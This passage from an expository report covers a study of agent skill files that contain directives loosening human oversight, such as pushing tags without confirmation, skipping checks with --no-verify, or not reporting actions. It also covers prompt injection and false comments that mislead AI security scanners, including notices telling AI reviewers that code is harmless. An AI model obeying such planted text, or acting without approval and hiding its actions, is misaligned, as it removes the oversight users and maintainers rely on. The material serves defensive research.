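| --yes | skip all prompts |

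## Never
- Push without confirmation.
```

Pushing a tag publishes a label that marks the new version. Step 3 under "Workflow" is an instruction to push the tag without asking anyone. This makes it a loosening directive, meaning one that reduces human control over what an agent does. Under "Never", nearly the same words forbid the agent to push without asking, which tightens oversight.

Step 4 is also a loosening directive, because `npx` can download and run a program, and `-y` skips the prompt to confirm the installation. The row under "Options" is also about skipping prompts, but it only documents what `--yes` does. Sanko and Tian call such a line a mention, which counts as neither loosening nor tightening.

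A search for "without confirmation" would return lines that remove a safeguard as well as lines that add one. A scanner has to check the heading each line falls under to tell them apart.

### From 1.53 million skills to 2,097 labels

The skills came from a dataset of 3.8 million `SKILL.md` files that Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues collected from public GitHub repositories in July 2026 and describe in *GitSkills* (2026). About half the files are exact copies of others. Sanko and Tian kept one copy of each file and removed those that weren't in English, were older than the format or didn't appear to be real skills, which left 1,527,281.

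They split each skill into units, such as a sentence, a bullet point, a table cell or a line of code. They then searched the units with 36 patterns for phrases like "without asking" and "auto-merge". About 1.37 million units matched, spread over a third of the skills. A match only made a unit a candidate, and a codebook (a written set of definitions and rules for labeling) determined what it meant. The codebook asks three questions in order:

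1. Does the unit concern human control over the agent?
2. Does it tell the agent what to do, or does it only describe something?
3. Does it leave people with more control or less?

Sanko, the first author, labeled or reviewed 2,097 units. For 1,000 of them, Claude Opus 5.5 served as a second coder, working independently from the same codebook. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

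κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of units on which the coders agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. It was 0.67 in the first round, when many disagreements concerned ordinary engineering instructions. After the researchers revised the codebook, it reached 0.82 on the final set of 400 units. If chance alone would produce 40% agreement, that corresponds to agreeing on about 89% of units.

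The agreement figure shows that a person and an AI model could apply the codebook in much the same way, but not that two people would. Sanko alone settled every disagreement. For most of the remaining units, Sanko reviewed a label that an AI model had already proposed, and that label may have influenced his judgment. Sanko and Tian therefore left those units out of the agreement figures.

Finally, they built a detector to label all 1.37 million candidates. It averages the answers of two inexpensive classifiers, one of which they trained on the hand-labeled units. On the final set, which they kept out of training, the detector flagged 61% of the loosening directives, and 70% of its flags were correct.

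### How common loosening directives are

The detector found at least one loosening directive in 5.8% of the skills, or about 88,000, and a tightening directive in 16.9%. Tightening was also more common in the hand-labeled sample, where 36.4% of distinct candidate units tightened oversight and 13.3% loosened it.

| What the directive affects | Example of loosening | Share of loosening directives | Share of tightening directives |
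|---|---|---|---|
| Options that skip prompts or override checks | Run the installer with `--yes` | 33.9% | 2.4% |
| Confirmation | Go ahead without asking the user | 27.4% | 46.3% |
| Stopping | Keep working until every task is finished | 16.0% | 1.0% |
| Safeguards | Save changes with `--no-verify` | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| Automatic actions | Save each completed change automatically | 6.2% | 4.1% |
| Reporting | Don't announce each saved change | 4.5% | 11.3% |
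| Consequential actions | Publish whenever you like | 3.0% | 20.2% |

Git records changes to a project, and its `--no-verify` option skips checks that would normally run first. AgentLens found that Aider could skip such checks because of a flaw in its code. One line of text in a skill can produce the same result, even if the agent's code has no such flaw.

An estimated 70.1% of loosening directives apply without conditions. The others apply only in certain situations, such as automated test runs or after the user has given permission. Someone may write an unconditional directive with only test runs in mind, but another person may copy it into a project where mistakes do more harm.

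Many of the directives are probably harmless. Skipping an installer's question saves time and often carries little risk. Sanko and Tian also count some instructions that only tell the agent to continue after an error, such as a failed test, but leaving those out would lower the 13.3% only to 12.7%. Only 12,484 skills, or 0.82% of the total, combine a loosening directive with destructive commands, administrator commands, or a download that runs immediately.

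The true share of skills with a loosening directive is probably higher than 5.8%, because the 36 patterns miss many ways of writing one, such as "No approval needed". To estimate how much the patterns miss, the researchers drew 250 skills at random, used the two classifiers to screen every unit in them, and labeled a sample of 319 units by hand. They estimate that the patterns capture 32% of loosening directives, with a 95% interval from 14% to 75%. One heavily weighted unit accounts for much of that uncertainty, and without it the estimate would be 61%.

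If the patterns capture about a third of the directives and the detector recognizes 61% of those, together they find only about a fifth. The number of skills with such a directive isn't necessarily five times the count, because some of the missed directives are in skills the researchers already counted, and the detector's false alarms inflate the count. The patterns miss an even larger share of the directives that tighten oversight, so they don't appear to exaggerate how much more often skill authors tighten oversight than loosen it.

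### Skills that run commands or install software

A loosening directive matters more in a skill that can change a computer than in one that formats text, so Sanko and Tian compared skills by what each skill has the agent do. They included only skills with at least one candidate unit.

They report the comparison as odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. With an odds ratio of 1.8, a 15% chance of containing a loosening directive would become about 24%. The ratios below compare skills of similar length with similar numbers of candidate units, since a skill with more sentences about oversight has more opportunities to include a loosening one.

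| What the skill includes | Loosening directive, with this feature | Without it | Odds ratio for loosening | Odds ratio for tightening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | 24.8% | 11.1% | 1.82 | 0.95 |
| Package installation | 29.7% | 14.7% | 1.82 | 0.59 |
| `sudo` (administrator commands) | 38.8% | 16.7% | 1.74 | 0.75 |
| A download that runs immediately | 40.6% | 16.9% | 1.31 | 0.77 |
| Changes recorded through Git | 32.4% | 15.3% | 1.09 | 2.01 |
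| References to passwords or keys | 19.1% | 15.6% | 0.77 | 0.92 |

Skills that run shell commands, install packages or use `sudo` have 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of containing a loosening directive. Their odds of containing a tightening directive are no higher, and for skills that install packages they are much lower. Skills that use Git are an exception, because many include rules against saving or overwriting work without approval.

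Part of the link with package installation may arise because a single command, such as `apt install -y`, can count both as installing a package and as skipping a prompt. The result for `sudo` is less certain than the result for shell commands. The link with `sudo` reversed when the researchers repeated the comparison on the hand-labeled units, although only 39 units were available.

Skills from repositories with many GitHub stars were as likely to contain loosening directives as similar skills from repositories with few.

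### A few sources and many copies

Sanko and Tian next asked whether people add loosening directives when they adapt someone else's skill. They grouped skills into families by comparing five-word sequences. Two skills belong together if at least 70% of the distinct sequences in the pair appear in both.

In 93.4% of adapted copies, the oversight directives were the same as in the earliest version. When people edited these directives, those that loosen oversight made up 20.3% of the units they added and 20.2% of the units they removed. Copying didn't make loosening more common overall. It appears in 5.8% of distinct skills and 5.4% of all skills when every exact copy is counted.

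But 2.4% of the families with any loosening directive account for half of all the copies that carry one. Among individual sentences, 960 of the 86,048 distinct loosening units account for half of all occurrences. The most common kind of loosening among the most copied units was an instruction not to report actions to the user.

Sanko and Tian recommend correcting the original skills instead of asking everyone who copied them to make changes. A person could read all 960 units in a few days. But a correction wouldn't reach existing copies automatically, because, as Destefanis and colleagues point out, developers reuse skills by copying folders and no central package manager distributes updates. The number of copies of a skill on GitHub also doesn't show how often agents load it, so a heavily copied skill may matter less than a rarely copied one that a large company uses every day.

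### What two skill scanners catch

Sanko and Tian tested two open-source skill scanners, Cisco's Skill Scanner and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, on the skills containing the 400 units of the final set. Of those units, 61 were loosening directives. Both scanners can apply fixed rules alone or add an AI model. A scanner received credit for a directive if it reported a problem of at least medium severity on that line or quoted the line in a finding.

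Both scanners used GPT-5.4. For comparison, the researchers had GPT-5.4 label the same 400 units using their codebook. They didn't use Claude Opus 5.5 because it had helped produce the labels and would have had an unfair advantage.

The published recall and precision correspond to these counts:

| Method | Caught, out of 61 | Missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco with GPT-5.4 | 9 | 52 | 14 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
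| NVIDIA with GPT-5.4 | 28 | 33 | about 75 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Cisco and NVIDIA combined | 31 | 30 | about 80 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 with the codebook | 37 | 24 | 15 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

Without the AI model, Cisco's rules caught 1 of the 61 loosening directives and NVIDIA's caught 13. Flagging units at random would give a precision of about 0.15, since 61 of the 400 units are loosening directives. NVIDIA's scanner did better than that with GPT-5.4, but a reader would still have to check nearly four flagged units for each loosening directive.

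The codebook's clearest advantage is that it raised 15 false alarms, compared with about 75 for NVIDIA's scanner. Its gain in recall is less certain because, with only 61 directives, the 95% intervals overlap (0.48 to 0.72 for the codebook and 0.34 to 0.58 for NVIDIA's scanner).

Some false alarms could lead an author to delete a safeguard to get a clean scan. About 24 of the lines that NVIDIA's scanner flagged, and 3 of those that Cisco's flagged, were tightening directives. For example, NVIDIA's rule against excessive agency flags "do not auto-approve" as well as instructions to approve automatically. With the codebook, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged only two tightening directives.

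When NVIDIA's scanner flagged a whole skill, the warning was even less informative. With GPT-5.4, the scanner flagged 90% of the skills that the researchers had chosen for a loosening unit, 79% of those chosen for a tightening unit, and 85% of those chosen for a unit that was neither. Some of those skills may have had other problems, but a user couldn't tell from the warning whether the skill reduced oversight.

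### Looking for malice and looking for lost oversight

Sanko and Tian conclude that the scanners are limited by the question they put to the model, not by the model itself, because the same model did much better when asked about oversight. A scanner built to find attacks looks for stolen passwords, hidden instructions and harmful code. An instruction to publish without asking for approval contains none of these, and its author usually means no harm.

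The scanners' other results partly support this explanation. Cisco's *Skill Scanner* documentation describes the scanner as a tool for detecting prompt injection, data theft and malicious code, and the scanner does much better at that job. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested it with another AI model, Qwen3.6, on skills they had sorted into malicious and benign. It missed 4.9% of the malicious skills and flagged 17.8% of the benign ones. That test scored whole skills instead of single lines, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those of Sanko and Tian.

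The explanation fits NVIDIA's scanner less well because that scanner does look for some losses of oversight. An earlier list of its rules, in NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* documentation, covers high-impact decisions made without a human in the loop and the use of `--force`, an option that often overrides a program's checks. These rules may be one reason it caught more than Cisco's scanner. But Yang, Ying and colleagues report that its AI stage ends with a review that keeps only findings confirmed as malicious. That review could discard a well-meant instruction to skip an approval, even if an earlier rule had caught it.

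The comparison changed the task as well as the question. Each scanner had to search a complete skill and report the right line, while GPT-5.4 with the codebook only had to label units that the search patterns had already selected. Coding agents looking for missing authorization checks also did far better when researchers told them which endpoint to examine. Some of the codebook's advantage may therefore come from the narrower task. The codebook also defined the correct answers, and neither scanner had those definitions. Giving GPT-5.4 the codebook and a complete skill would be a fairer test of how much the question matters.

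Adding the oversight question to existing scanners would cost only roughly a dollar per 1,000 units with GPT-5.4. Deciding what to do with the answers is harder, because users already receive so many warnings. Yang, Ying and colleagues report that on ClawHub, a public site for sharing skills, NVIDIA's scanner recommends against installing 45.8% of the skills it has analyzed. Scanners also disagree with each other. *After the Party* (2026) compared three of them on 61,990 listings and found that at least one flagged 24,148 listings, but all three flagged only 446.

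*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,153 combinations of a skill flagged as possibly malicious and its repository, and only 15 still looked suspicious when the rest of the repository was considered. Loosening directives need a different kind of review, because a respectable project can contain an instruction that removes an approval its users wanted. Developers who judge a scanner only by how well it separates malicious skills from benign ones will count a warning about such an instruction as a false alarm.

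Sanko and Tian suggest that a loosening directive should be reviewed, not automatically rejected. Often the author can keep the convenience by adding a condition, such as using `--yes` only in automated tests. Companies that make agents could also warn users when a skill they are installing contains unconditional directives.

A scanner can also look for weaknesses in well-meant skills without flagging every directive. Gandhi and colleagues built one that looks for places where outside text could control an agent's actions or where a skill bypasses an approval. It reported 59 findings in 1,587 skills from popular repositories, and three analysts confirmed 53 of them. This approach gives developers fewer reports to read, but it can miss an instruction that removes an approval without giving an attacker a way in.

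Analyzing a skill alone, whether with a scanner or the codebook, can't show what the agent will do. Sanko and Tian studied the text of skills and didn't test whether agents follow it. A scanner would have to examine the skill together with the harness and the user's permission settings to determine whether "push the tag without confirmation" removes the only approval step.

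## Limiting what the scanning agent itself can do

When an agentic scanner checks a stranger's skill for directives that loosen safeguards, the text it reads could mislead it as it could any other agent with tools. Such a scanner often reads code, comments and prompts from untrusted people, because it is used to check their work.

Such text can change what the scanner does, for example by leading it to run a command or copy a password into its report. It can also change the scanner's verdict. In the customer-deletion program, a comment in `nightly.py` might state that the database holds every deletion until a manager approves it. The model might then accept the nightly route without looking for that approval step. But the comment may be false, either because its author lied or because someone has since removed the step.

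### OpenAI's security review, step by step

OpenAI's *Combining security scanners with the Agents SDK* (2026) is a worked example, with code, in which AI agents judge the findings of two rule-based scanners. It covers five source files from two web applications whose developers made them vulnerable on purpose. The review has seven steps:

1. The user grants up to three approvals: for downloading files, running the scanners and calling AI models. The program stops before any step that lacks its approval.
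2. The program downloads fixed versions of the five files and compares each with a stored hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
3. Semgrep, with five rules, and Bandit search the files. If either misses a file it should have read, the review stops. The program combines reports of the same kind of issue at the same place into one candidate.
4. A manager agent assigns each candidate to a specialist agent for injection, authentication or configuration.
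5. Each specialist receives the relevant code and describes the attacker's input, the nearest control, any evidence against the finding and any "proof gap", meaning a missing fact that could change the judgment.
6. A validator agent labels each candidate as confirmed, not actionable or needing review.
7. The program checks the hashes, line numbers and scanner coverage again. It then turns one project's confirmed findings into a repair request for Codex, which a person can review first.

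In the run that OpenAI published, the agents confirmed six of ten candidates, dismissed two and left two for review. One dismissed candidate was a database query that included a user's input. An earlier line accepts only digits, so nobody could use the input to alter the query. A similar query in the other application needed review because the code checks the user's coupon code first, but the rules for that check weren't in the five files. A call to `human_approves` would need review for the same reason if the function's code were missing.

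### What the code guarantees and what the model judges

| Property of OpenAI's review | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| No download, scan or model call happens without approval | Code |
| Specialists see source code only from the verified files | Code |
| Specialists and the validator can't run commands or open files | Code, which gives them no such tools |
| Each candidate gets exactly one specialist review | Code |
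| No finding with an open proof gap counts as confirmed | Code |
| The right specialist reviews each candidate | The manager's judgment |
| Agents treat text in the files as evidence, never as instructions | An instruction in the prompt |
| Agents notice the proof gaps and reach the right verdict | The specialists' and validator's judgment |

Every candidate has an identifier, and the program stops the review if an identifier is unknown, duplicated or missing, so planted text can't make a candidate disappear even if it causes an agent to skip that candidate. The program also keeps every proof gap that a specialist records, even if the validator disagrees.

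But the program can't check whether a reason for dismissing a candidate is true. If a false comment leads a specialist to conclude that a control exists, the specialist may record no proof gap, so the program has nothing to keep. The validator then reads the same code with the same model, so it may make the same mistake. The dismissed candidate still stays in the results with the reason beside it, so a person can question it.

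The published run is weak evidence of how well the agents would judge unfamiliar code, because the prompts already contain rules for most of the cases in it. For example, the agents must leave a query for review if an earlier check's rules are missing, and must treat a missing timeout as minor if the request goes to a fixed address. OpenAI recommends a separate evaluation and human review before anyone uses the workflow in production.

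The agents also judge only what the scanners flag. Two of the ten candidates were about something missing, in both cases a time limit on a web request. No agent would consider a missing approval step unless a scanner had a rule for it. If the scanners find no candidates, the program labels the review "partial" instead of reporting that the code is clean.

### Workers that can only read and search

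OpenAI's specialists can't open another file when they need one. Avala's *Scanning a whole repo with confined LLM workers* (2026) describes a less restricted scanner. It first uses fixed patterns to find suspicious code across a whole project, then divides the matches into batches and gives each batch to a separate agent, called a worker.

A worker has three tools, which read a file, search text and find files by name. The harness offers no tool for writing, running commands or using the network, so a request to do any of these fails no matter what the worker has read. Reading needs limits too, because a worker could otherwise copy a private key from elsewhere on the computer into its report. The harness confines each worker to the scanned directory. It rejects links that lead outside that directory, and it rejects hidden files such as `.env`, where developers often keep passwords. It checks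 searches separately, because a search that starts in a permitted folder could otherwise reach hidden files below it.

Such a worker can follow a call from `nightly.py` into `harness.py`, and the tests by Yang, Kang and colleagues suggest that this freedom helps a model find missing checks. But it also exposes the model to more untrusted text. A read-only worker also can't run the software to confirm a finding, the way AgentLens does.

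The ban on hidden files also prevents this scanner from finding loosening directives in a project's Claude Code skills, because Claude Code keeps those skills in a hidden folder named `.claude`.

If a worker runs out of time or rounds, or returns output the program can't read, the scan ends with exit code 3, which means incomplete coverage, even if the other workers found nothing. Code 2 means the scan found problems at or above a chosen severity. Code 0 means the workers analyzed every batch and found no such problem. If the agent that combines the results returns malformed output, the program keeps the workers' original findings and reports incomplete coverage.

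A scan can still end with code 0 when workers haven't opened every file, because they start only from files that match a pattern. Avala's patterns match problems such as injection, weak cryptography and passwords in code. `nightly.py` contains none of these, so a worker might never open it.

### Why a silent pass is the worst error

An empty report can mean that the code is clean, that the model misjudged it, or that the model never received it. Evron (2026), in *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet*, studied the last case in 12 open-source scanners, two of which he helps maintain. He found 13 ways in which the software around the model can lose a real flaw. He calls a loss silent if nothing in the output users receive identifies what the scanner skipped, even if a log does.

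Some of these losses turn a failure into a pass. One scanner accepted a flaw only if the model's reply began with "TRUE", so it counted a badly formatted reply as no vulnerability. Another skipped any project that already had a results file, even if the code had changed since. Evron didn't measure how often such losses happen in real projects, and developers fixed many of them before he published.

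A silent pass does more harm than a false alarm because it gives the developer nothing to check. A false alarm at least points to a line of code, and the developer may know that the safeguard is in the database. If a scanner never opens `nightly.py`, it sees only the chat route to the deletion, finds the approval there, and reports that every route has a safeguard. That is true of the routes it examined, but a reader will take it to mean every route in the program. The gap will probably go unnoticed until the nightly job deletes the wrong customers.

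An incomplete search is also a bigger problem for a scanner that looks for missing safeguards than for one that looks for bad patterns. A scanner that stops halfway can still correctly report a password in a source file, because the password is a problem whatever the other files contain. But it can't establish that every route requires approval, because any unread file might contain a route that doesn't.

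Evron therefore recommends reporting "not analyzed" separately from "clean". OpenAI's "partial" label and Avala's exit code 3 make this distinction for failures that a program can detect. Neither helps when an agent reads the right code, relies on a false assurance and returns a well-formed answer.

### The case against using agents for this work

Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organization, showed that text planted in an open-source project could lead Claude Code and Codex to run an attacker's program on the computer of someone who had asked for a security review. The institute's July 2026 brief, *Friendly Fire*, recommends against using any agent that reads untrusted data if the agent can run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems, or if its output informs security decisions. The last condition rules out nearly every agentic scanner,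 including read-only ones.

A model receives its task and the scanned code as one stream of text, and the AI Now Institute argues that the model can't reliably separate instructions from data. The institute considers this a limitation of the model's design that developers can't fix within the model. It also expects human oversight to fail where people are short of time, because they come to trust the agent or get tired of its prompts.

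This argument is stronger for scanners than for most other agents. A scanner of outside code reads whatever the code's author chose to write, while an assistant that sorts email encounters hostile text only occasionally. If the scanner is public, the code's author can try different wordings on a private copy until one works. A defense that stops 99 out of 100 attempts offers little protection against someone who can make 1,000. A successful attack may also go unnoticed, because a false clean report looks the same as a true one.

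The demonstration supports only part of the advice. According to The Hacker News (2026), both agents were in an autonomous mode that let them approve their own commands. The demonstration is good evidence against letting a scanner run code on a computer that holds anything valuable, but it didn't test a worker that can only read.

Following the advice in full would also mean losing findings that simpler tools miss, such as the authorization flaws that ABSENTIA found and rule-based scanners didn't. A misled agent is more dangerous when its clean report replaces human review, because one false comment can then be enough to hide a missing safeguard. Reviewers who use the agent's findings only as an addition to their own review are roughly as well off as they would have been without it.

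### Read-only access and the verdict

Read-only access prevents most harmful actions by a scanning agent, as long as the harness enforces it. But the agent's job is to report whether safeguards exist, and it can still get that wrong.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested how models respond to false claims about whether code contains needed checks. They gave models C or C++ functions, along with notes from a program that analyzes code. Some notes falsely stated that a missing check was present, and others that an existing check was missing. One DeepSeek model recognized 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes, and 64% with false assurances about the same operations. Detection also fell significantly in four of seven other models, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False reports of missing checks didn't significantly lower accuracy in any model.

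The DeepSeek model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. The original difference seems to come mostly from whether the model searches for the check, which it is more likely to do when told the check is missing than when told it exists. Accepting false assurances is the more serious error for a scanner of missing safeguards, because they hide the gaps it should find.

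These results are relevant to OpenAI's design, where the validator is given the specialists' conclusions and told to treat them as hypotheses. Liu and Gao tried a similar approach by presenting assurances as claims to verify. It worked well on the first set of functions but not reliably on a second. They got better results by checking each claim in a separate model call and showing the auditor which claims the code contradicted. On new functions with false assurances, this raised the DeepSeek model's detection from 54% to 66%. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, which could be due to chance.

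In that experiment, the false claims came from a supposed analysis tool, not from the scanned code. Results for comments in the code are less consistent. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, added misleading comments to 100 vulnerable code samples and found no significant effect on detection in any of eight models. But he wrote the comments in advance and didn't adapt them to a model's answers. In an experiment cited by Liu and Gao, Alexopoulos and colleagues kept refining the descriptions of proposed code changes and hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from AI review systems. Tests with fixed comments therefore probably understate what a persistent attacker can do.

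Claims about safeguards elsewhere in a project seem especially effective at misleading AI reviewers. In *SEVRA-BENCH* (2026), the reviewers often accepted unverified claims that another mechanism already did the job of a deleted security check.

People already try to influence AI reviewers outside experiments. In March 2026, the internet company Cloudflare found a script with thousands of lines of notices telling AI reviewers that the code was harmless (*Threat report*, 2026). Cloudflare then added such notices to 100 known malicious or abusive scripts. Twenty notices lowered one cheaper model's detection rate from 90% to 67%, but none of the three most advanced models did worse.

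File size mattered far more than the added notices. Even without the notices, the models detected only about 18% of the scripts larger than three megabytes, compared with nearly all of those under 500 kilobytes. Some of the large files didn't fit into the models' input, so the program cut them short. A scanner that cuts files short without reporting it can pass a file it has only partly read, even when no one is trying to deceive it.

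Cloudflare recommends removing comments before analysis. Thornton found that this made weaker models miss more flaws, because comments also contain useful information. This approach is even less suitable for agent projects, where the scanner also has to examine prompts and skills. A rule to treat scanned text as evidence and never as instructions is also harder for a model to follow when that text is itself instructions to an agent.

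Evron recommends never dismissing a finding on the basis of a comment alone. He also describes a test that doesn't require a list of known flaws. A developer changes a program's comments or file names without changing what it does, then checks whether the scanner reports the same findings. For the customer-deletion program, a developer could add the false comment about a manager's approval to `nightly.py` and run the scan again. If the finding disappears, the scanner treated the comment as a safeguard.

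## How developers respond to reported gaps

A scanner's finding makes an agent safer only if someone adds the missing safeguard. Most studies of these scanners report the findings but not what developers did about them. Evidence on that comes from a few public records on particular agents and from broader research on security reports.

Developers acknowledge a report when they reply to it, accept it when they agree that the software should change, and fix the gap when they make a change that closes it. They ignore a report if they never respond. They can also acknowledge a report but reject it, or accept it but never fix the gap.

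### What happened to the AgentLens and IAL-Scan findings

Of the 44 vulnerabilities that AgentLens confirmed, 12 have CVE identifiers (four in Aider, three in MetaGPT and five in Roo-Code). A CVE identifier doesn't prove that the developers have fixed the flaw, or even that they consider it a flaw. For example, one of Aider's identifiers, for skipping a project's checks, came from VulDB, an independent vulnerability database (GCVE, 2026).

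Lv and colleagues don't report how many of the 44 vulnerabilities developers have acknowledged, accepted or fixed. None of the 12 public entries concerns Goose or Cline, which account for 20 of the 44. The researchers are withholding details of the undisclosed flaws, so developers may have fixed some of them privately.

Public records give the outcome for three of the missing safeguards:

| Reported gap | Acknowledged | Accepted | Fixed |
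|---|---|---|---|
| Aider saves changes without running the project's checks | No response on record | No | No |
| Aider requests a web address without checking where it leads | Not stated | Not by July 2026 | A proposed fix was waiting |
| Roo-Code can change files outside its workspace | Yes | No, because the project has ended | No |

According to the record published in May 2026, the project had received a report of the first gap but had not responded. That sentence was still there after an update in July. It could be out of date, since the people who maintain the database may not hear about a reply.

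Someone had submitted a pull request, or proposed code change, to fix the second gap. It takes effect only once a maintainer, who decides what changes enter the open-source project, merges it. In May, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10177* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, described the fix as awaiting acceptance. GitLab's *CVE-2026-10177* (2026) still described it that way after an update on July 7.

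The public description of this flaw also seems to point to the wrong code. It places the problem in `api_docs.py`. But in the test that Lv and colleagues describe, `api_docs.py` was a file they asked Aider to write, and the missing check was in Aider's own `scrape` function. A maintainer who looked for `api_docs.py` in Aider's code would probably not find it.

Roo-Code's developers did reply. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81837* (2026) and *CVE-2026-81834* (2026) both quote them calling it "a project we no longer support" and explaining that they had archived the repository. They are therefore unlikely to fix any of the five Roo-Code flaws. Lv and colleagues chose Roo-Code as a widely used agent with more than 24,000 GitHub stars, so some people may still run it. These public records give them a reason to switch to another agent.

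Even less is known about how developers respond to reports of missing stopping limits. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed the 68 loops in *When Agents Do Not Stop* by reading the code themselves. The paper doesn't mention reporting the loops to the projects, so it provides no data on replies, fixes or rejections.

No published study appears to have measured how often developers add a missing safeguard to an agent after someone reports the gap. The closest figure comes from Xiong and colleagues, who found 69 harness bugs that developers confirmed, but these include many kinds of bug, and the developers may not have fixed them all.

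### Why a missing safeguard is easier to dispute than a crash

Someone who reports a missing safeguard has to show both what the program does and that it should do something else, because the program may be doing exactly what its developer wrote it to do. With a crash, the developer and the reporter usually agree that something is wrong, and the developer can reproduce the crash with input the reporter supplies.

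A maintainer can answer that the behavior is intentional, that preventing the harm is the user's responsibility, or that another part of the system already prevents it. Any of these answers may be correct.

The dispute over Aider's skipped checks is about whether the skipping is intentional. Git can run a project's own checks, called pre-commit hooks, before it records a change, for example to reject code that contains a password. Lv and colleagues treat Aider's failure to run the hooks as a vulnerability, and the CVE record classifies it as a "protection mechanism failure". But *Git integration*, a page of Aider's documentation, describes skipping the hooks as the default and lists an option, `--git-commit-verify`, that turns them on.

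There are reasonable arguments for and against Aider's default of skipping the checks in a project's hooks. Aider records each of its edits separately so that users can undo them, and running every check after every small edit could be slow and could block half-finished work. Users can still run the checks before they share the code. But the person who set up the hooks may not be the person using Aider, and may not know that a colleague's agent skips them. The documentation shows that the default is deliberate, which doesn't settle whether it is a good one.

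Vulnerability records assume an attacker, which makes this kind of disagreement harder to settle. The record for Aider describes someone manipulating its setting, possibly remotely, although the checks are already off by default. It rates the flaw 6.3 out of 10 (medium) under one version of the standard scoring system and as low as 2.1 under a newer one. An automated forecast from October estimated about a 0.2% chance that anyone would exploit it within 30 days. A maintainer could reasonably decide from these numbers that the problem can wait, but the scores don't account for the agent's ordinary mistakes, which the checks also catch and which require no attacker.

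Aider's web requests raise the question of whether the user is responsible for them. In the researchers' test, a project's README presented an address as the documentation for an internal service, and the user asked Aider to fetch it. The address actually belonged to a cloud metadata service, where programs on a rented server can look up the server's settings and sometimes temporary access keys.

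A maintainer could argue that the user requested the page and confirmed the request, but Lv and colleagues point out that the confirmation doesn't check where the address leads. The risk also depends on where Aider runs. A personal laptop usually has no metadata service to reach, but on a cloud server the request could expose the keys. A check in `scrape` would cover both situations, although it might also stop users from having Aider read pages on their own network.

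It can also be unclear which developers are responsible for a gap. Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks apply default limits to the whole of a repeating path, and that application developers set their own caps on rounds and retries. Following both recommendations would give an agent two layers of protection, but if neither group has followed them, each can tell the person who reports the gap that the missing limit was the other's job.

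OpenClaw's maintainers accept that restricting the agent's workspace protects people, but they have had a related disagreement with some users about whether the protection is worth the inconvenience. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), they describe getting complaints when they tightened the restrictions, but looser restrictions could expose the project to security incidents. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, calls balancing convenience with a safe enough default a hard game.

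A maintainer's claim that a safeguard exists elsewhere is the easiest response to check, as long as the maintainer can say where it is. In all six of IAL-Scan's false alarms, the safeguard did exist elsewhere. The claim is harder to check when the safeguard is in a hosting service or a company's network. The reporter can't inspect those, and the maintainer can't be sure that everyone who installs the software has the same protection.

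A careful report can deal with these answers in advance. If someone reports only that the nightly job in the customer-deletion program erases records without approval, the maintainer may reply that the job is supposed to do that. The report is much harder to dismiss if it quotes the company's policy on deletions, shows that the chat route requires approval, and points out that `run_tool` only logs the call. The maintainer can still say that the database has a safeguard, but someone can check whether it does.

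### Maintainers with too many reports

Even a careful report has to compete for attention. The evidence on this concerns security reports in general, not missing safeguards in agents specifically.

In March 2026, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* described maintainers receiving many poor reports written by AI. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week, and that each report takes two to eight hours to handle. Some projects now receive hundreds at once. Many submitters can't answer follow-up questions about the flaws they claim to have found.

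Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports it received in 2025 were legitimate. If Robinson's figure applied to curl, its maintainers would spend at least 40 to 160 hours for each real flaw. Stenberg closed the program that paid people for reports, then began accepting reports again a month later without paying for them.

A maintainer who ignores a report in these conditions hasn't necessarily judged it to be wrong. But maintainers who reject every AI-written report will miss some real flaws. Axios also notes that an AI agent from the security company Aisle found three flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source libraries.

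Agent projects have the same problem. OpenClaw's maintainers say the project has thousands of issues and pull requests, and that some contributors open hundreds at a time. Some people copied other contributors' pull requests to build a reputation, because the project displayed how many of each person's changes it had merged. The maintainers now look for evidence that a contributor has thought about the change, such as screenshots of tests or a transcript of the conversation with the AI agent that wrote it.

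This kind of evidence is harder to provide for a missing safeguard than for a crash, because a screenshot can't show that no approval step exists anywhere on a route through the code. The maintainer has to follow the route or trust that the reporter did. A scanner that reports dozens of possible gaps therefore leaves much of the work to the maintainer, unless someone else checks the findings first.

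### Reports that arrive with a patch

Experts can reduce that work by checking the findings and writing the fixes. The security company Trail of Bits tried this in June 2026 in Patch the Planet, a project with OpenAI. Its engineers used AI models, including GPT-5.5-Cyber, to search 19 open-source projects, among them curl and Python, and dealt with the false alarms themselves.

Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* gives the public results of the first week. The team submitted 64 pull requests, and maintainers merged 37 (58%). The team also filed 51 issues, and maintainers had closed 19 with a fix (37%). The other 32 may include issues that maintainers had accepted but not yet fixed and others they had ignored.

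The two percentages don't show that a patch makes a fix more likely. The pull requests also included new tests, scanning tools and features, which maintainers may have merged for other reasons. Many reports went through private channels and aren't in the totals. One week is a short time for volunteers to respond.

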